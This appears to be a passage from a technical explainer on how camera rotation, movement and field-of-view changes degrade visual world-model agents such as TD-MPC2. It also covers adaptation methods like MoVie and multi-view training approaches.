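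Readings from the robot's joints could help identify the cause, since a new wall colour doesn't affect them. If the model still predicts the joints well while its image error jumps, the cause is probably visual. This wouldn't always work, because a heavier block may move differently without disturbing the joints much, and a visual change can shift the model's image code enough to spoil the joint predictions too. Researchers could measure how often it works by recolouring the floor in some episodes, changing the gravity in others and doing both in the rest. They could then check whether the cause can be identified from the joint and image errors, and whether the matching update restores the return.

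## Why are camera changes harder than colour changes?

An encoder that has only seen one viewpoint can infer the walker's posture from where things appear in the image. Moving or rotating the camera shifts those positions, so the encoder gets the posture wrong, whereas a colour change leaves them the same. Colour augmentation doesn't prepare the encoder for camera changes, because filtering an image or blending in a photograph doesn't change where the walker's legs appear.

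*MoVie* (Yang, Ze and Xu, 2023) describes an encoder with this weakness, from TD-MPC, the predecessor of TD-MPC2. Its convolutional layers reduce the image to a 3 × 3 grid of features. These layers respond to a leg in much the same way wherever it appears, but the final layer has separate weights for each grid cell. If a new viewpoint moves the leg into the next cell, different weights apply and the latent state changes.

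### A reaching arm

Suppose a flat arm reaches for a target on a wall, and a distant camera faces the wall. The encoder extracts the positions of the fingertip and the target from the pixels. At each step, the agent moves the fingertip half the apparent distance towards the target.

If the camera slides 10 cm to the right, everything appears 10 cm too far to the left. The encoder gets both positions wrong, but the direction and distance between them are still right, so the arm reaches the target. (An agent that works out its joint angles from the fingertip's position would have more trouble, because it would assume that the shoulder was still at its old pixel.)

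Now suppose the camera rolls around its line of sight by an angle $\theta$. The target appears in the wrong direction, and every movement is off by $\theta$. After each step, the remaining distance is the previous distance multiplied by

$$\sqrt{1.25 - \cos\theta}.$$

| Camera roll | Distance remaining after each step |
|---|---|
| 0° | 50% |
| 30° | 62% |
| 60° | 87% |
| 90° | 112% |

When the camera angle changes by 30°, the arm takes a curved path but still reaches its target. Beyond about 76°, it moves further from the target with every step. The encoder's error also changes as the arm moves, whereas a new background in the earlier toy example added the same error everywhere.

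Moving the camera around to the side causes foreshortening. At an angle of 60°, horizontal distances look half as long. Parts of the arm then look shorter than they ever did in training, so the image may not match any posture the encoder has learned.

The effect of an action also looks different from a new angle. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) found that when models infer actions from ordinary videos, the inferred actions are relative to the camera, so the right one depends on the camera's position as well as on what the robot should do.

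### Rotated cameras in the Control Suite

Park and colleagues tested camera rotations separately from their seven main shifts. In the fixed version, they drew a new camera position at the start of each episode. Its two viewing angles and its roll could each differ from the original by up to 27° at the easy level and 72° at the hard level. In the drifting version, the camera started the same way, then moved along a smooth random path. None of the agents had trained on rotated views.

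Performance fell sharply for every agent, including VIGOR, and none kept reliable control. Rotating the camera changed the perspective, made limbs look shorter and altered which parts of the body were in front. In the pole swing-up task, the cart and pole sometimes left the image entirely.

The test changed the camera's distance as well as its rotation, so it doesn't isolate the effect of rotation. By Park and colleagues' formula, the easy camera was always closer, at 0.15 to 0.75 times the original distance. Some of the loss could therefore come from the body appearing larger or partly cropped in the image.

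VIGOR, a version of TD-MPC2 with augmentation and consistency losses, performs much better under the small camera movements in the main test. These movements shift the camera by at most 0.15 units along each axis and don't change its orientation. For a camera three units away with a 45° field of view, a sideways shift of 0.15 moves the image by about 4 pixels out of 64. VIGOR's weak augmentation shifts training images by up to 4 pixels, so it would already have trained on changes of about this size. Its good results in this test are therefore weak evidence that it can handle a camera on the other side of the room.

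The Dreamer-type agent that Fang, Du and colleagues tested lost more than half of its return on the walker when its images were rotated by just 20°. The reaching arm would easily tolerate that angle, but the walker has to balance. In a tilted image, an upright walker looks as if it is falling, and the agent could make it fall by trying to correct its posture.

### Absolute and relative positions

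The sliding camera did little harm to the reaching arm's performance because the agent used the distance between two objects. In *Before We Adapt*, Mesbah and Wu (2026) tested how much this choice of information affects a world model. They trained TD-MPC in one room of a grid world and tested it elsewhere without updating it. The agent received numbers instead of images, so the experiment is only an analogy for a camera shift.

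One version of the agent received its global coordinates and direction. Another received its direction and its distance from the nearest obstacle on each side, and a third received all of these. In the cleanest test, the researchers moved the room by 26 or 39 cells but kept its layout and rules. When the agent relied on coordinates, its error in predicting the next latent state grew with the size of the move. The error stayed much more stable when the agent relied on distances.

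Mesbah and Wu also trained linear probes in the training room to read the agent's direction and its position within the room from TD-MPC's latent states, then applied the probes unchanged to the moved rooms. The probes failed most when the agent's input contained only absolute position and direction. Direction still meant the same thing in the moved rooms and was still explicit in the input, so learning a latent state did not by itself separate direction from location.

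The distance-based input had an unfair advantage, as Mesbah and Wu acknowledge, because moving the room leaves all those distances unchanged. An encoder has to extract such relations from pixels by itself. Relative positions would also only partly solve the camera problem, because a sideways slide leaves them unchanged but a roll changes their direction and a side view changes their length.

### Adapting to a new view

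The agent can adapt by learning to undo the camera's movement. MoVie, the method that Yang and colleagues developed, adds spatial transformers to TD-MPC's encoder at test time. A spatial transformer is a small network that looks at an image or a grid of features and chooses how to shift, rotate, stretch or skew it. It does this by choosing six numbers, $p_1$ to $p_6$. For each point $(x, y)$ in its output, it copies the value from the input point

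$$(p_1 x + p_2 y + p_3,\;\; p_4 x + p_5 y + p_6).$$

The numbers $p_3$ and $p_6$ shift the image, and the other four rotate, stretch and skew it. MoVie puts one transformer before the first convolutional layer and another after it. As the agent acts, MoVie keeps the dynamics model frozen and trains the encoder to reduce the difference between the predicted and encoded next latent states, updating the transformers faster than the rest of the encoder.

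With the reaching arm, if the camera only slides, the fingertip still appears to move as predicted, so the training error is zero and there is nothing to learn from. If the camera rolls by 30°, each movement appears in the wrong direction, and the error is about half the length of the movement. Turning the image back removes this error. In most real tasks, a slide would also cause some error, because the result of an action depends on where the ground or the joint limits are.

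Yang and colleagues trained agents from one fixed view and then tested them for 20 episodes in each of four altered views. The tasks were 11 from the Control Suite, four for a robot arm called xArm, and three for a simulated hand from a set called Adroit. Each cell shows the result without adaptation, then with MoVie:

| Tasks | Training view | New position | Wider field of view | Moving camera | Shaking camera |
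|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control Suite, return | 852 | 396 → 623 | 527 → 771 | 606 → 674 | 442 → 558 |
| xArm, success | 87% | 16% → 46% | 34% → 75% | 20% → 42% | 42% → 45% |
| Adroit, success | 74% | 8% → 34% | 31% → 68% | 15% → 45% | 30% → 63% |

MoVie recovers most of the loss when the field of view widens. On the Control Suite, the wider view makes everything look about 17% smaller, which lowers the return on walking from 945 to 240. A spatial transformer can enlarge the image again, and MoVie brings the return back to 920.

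A camera in a new position is harder to correct for. Near objects move more in the image than distant ones, so no single stretch or rotation fits the whole scene. MoVie still helps on average, but more than half of the xArm attempts fail. In another test, with the cheetah, the return was 658 in the training view, 467 in easy new viewpoints and 215 in hard ones.

Camera shake also makes stationary objects appear to move, because the agent estimates speed from successive frames. MoVie transforms each frame separately to account for this, but it gains only three points on xArm.

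Adapting the encoder works much better when the dynamics model stays frozen. When Yang and colleagues let both adapt, the return on spinning an object, averaged over the four views, fell from 747 to 211. The encoder and dynamics model can learn to match each other without producing the latent states that the policy and value function were trained on.

MoVie needs no rewards or special training data, but it needs experience in the new view, typically a few episodes or less than one. Yang and colleagues did not test it on real robots.

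Pre-trained features may reduce the need for adaptation. On two of the Control Suite tasks, PIE-G, a model-free agent with a frozen pre-trained encoder, averaged 782 across the four views without adapting, compared with 853 for MoVie. SVEA, which uses strong augmentation, averaged 517, while DrQ-v2, which only shifts its training images slightly, averaged 673. In the original view, SVEA had scored slightly higher than DrQ-v2. Augmentation that protects an agent from new colours can therefore fail to help with a new camera angle.

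### Training on several cameras

Developers can avoid adaptation by collecting images from many viewpoints beforehand. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-View Masked World Models for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, trained an autoencoder on synchronised videos of the same scene from different cameras. In each frame, they hid one whole view and parts of the others, and the autoencoder had to reconstruct all the views. Reconstructing the hidden view well required inferring the objects' positions from the other views. They then trained a Dreamer-type world model on the autoencoder's frozen features.

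To test robustness, Seo and colleagues moved and turned the simulated camera at the start of each training episode. They then used the trained agent to control a real robot arm, with an uncalibrated camera, and pick up a cup from 20 positions in each of three views. It succeeded in 74.7% of attempts. A version whose autoencoder learned from single views, with the same amount of training data, succeeded in 11.3%. Varying the camera was therefore not enough without a training objective that connected the views.

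Seo and colleagues also tried replacing the moved cameras with ordinary augmentation, which rotated and shifted images from one fixed camera, but this worked much less well. Rotating a photograph of a cup never shows the cup's other side, so the altered images contain no new information about its shape or depth.

Pang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning View-Invariant World Models for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, go further and separate the scene from the camera. Let $x_i^n$ be the image of state $i$ from camera $n$. One encoder, $\mathrm{enc}_S$, should describe the state, and another, $\mathrm{enc}_V$, should describe the view. The main part of the loss is

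$$-\ln p\big(x_i^n \mid \mathrm{enc}_S(x_i^j),\, \mathrm{enc}_V(x_m^n)\big).$$

The decoder has to produce the image of state $i$ seen from camera $n$, but it gets the state from a different camera's image and the view from an image of a different state. All information about the arm's posture must therefore come through $\mathrm{enc}_S$, which can't simply pass on the pixel layout of the target image. The world model and policy use only the output of $\mathrm{enc}_S$.

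This method, ReViWo, needs images from several cameras, labelled by viewpoint, and also uses a large collection of robot videos without labels. The recordings of actions and rewards can all come from one fixed camera. Pang and colleagues tested it with cameras 10° to 90° away from that position and with continuous shaking. Its performance held up, while the other methods lost much of theirs. This test was less strict than Park and colleagues' test, because ReViWo's encoder had learned from many viewpoints even though its policy had learned from one.

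More recent work still focuses on using several cameras. *Cross-View World Models* trains a model to predict the future as seen from another viewpoint, and *Learning to Act Robustly with View-Invariant Latent Actions* (2026) matches inferred actions across viewpoints, not just scenes. *ViewDreamer* (2026) runs a video generator for each camera and links them through a shared representation. Its gains were largest outside the training conditions, including under new viewpoints, but the tests used at most four cameras and a limited range of positions. Wrist cameras remained difficult because they move quickly.

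The model in *Structured 4D Latent Predictive Model for Robot Planning* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calculates much of the geometry instead of learning it. It uses depth measurements and the known position of each camera to place image features in a three-dimensional grid. A cup then stays in the same cell when a camera moves, if the system knows the camera's new position. This requires calibrated cameras that measure depth, and an unnoticed bump to one of them would put the cup in the wrong cell.

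### When the view hides the state

Some views don't contain the information the agent needs. If the camera in the reaching example moves to 90°, it sees the wall edge-on. A fingertip 10 cm to the left of the target and one 10 cm to the right then look almost the same from far away, but they require opposite movements. A spatial transformer could stretch the 60° image to twice its width, but stretching can't help at 90° because the wall has no width in the image.

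Training on more cameras may help the model infer what is probably hidden in a single test image, such as the far side of a familiar cup, but it can't supply information the image lacks, such as which of two equally likely positions is the true one. Memory can help if an earlier image showed the missing part and little has changed since. Otherwise the agent needs another camera at test time. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) combines head and wrist cameras because hidden objects and camera movement can make a change ambiguous in any single view.

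Researchers could train a new agent entirely in the altered view to test whether the camera change hides necessary information or the original agent's encoder fails to extract it. If the new agent matched the original agent's return in the original view, the altered images would contain enough information, and the original agent's failure would come from how it encoded them. If the new agent also failed, the images might lack information, or the task might only be harder to learn from that angle. Giving the new agent the true state of the hidden objects would then show whether missing information was the problem.
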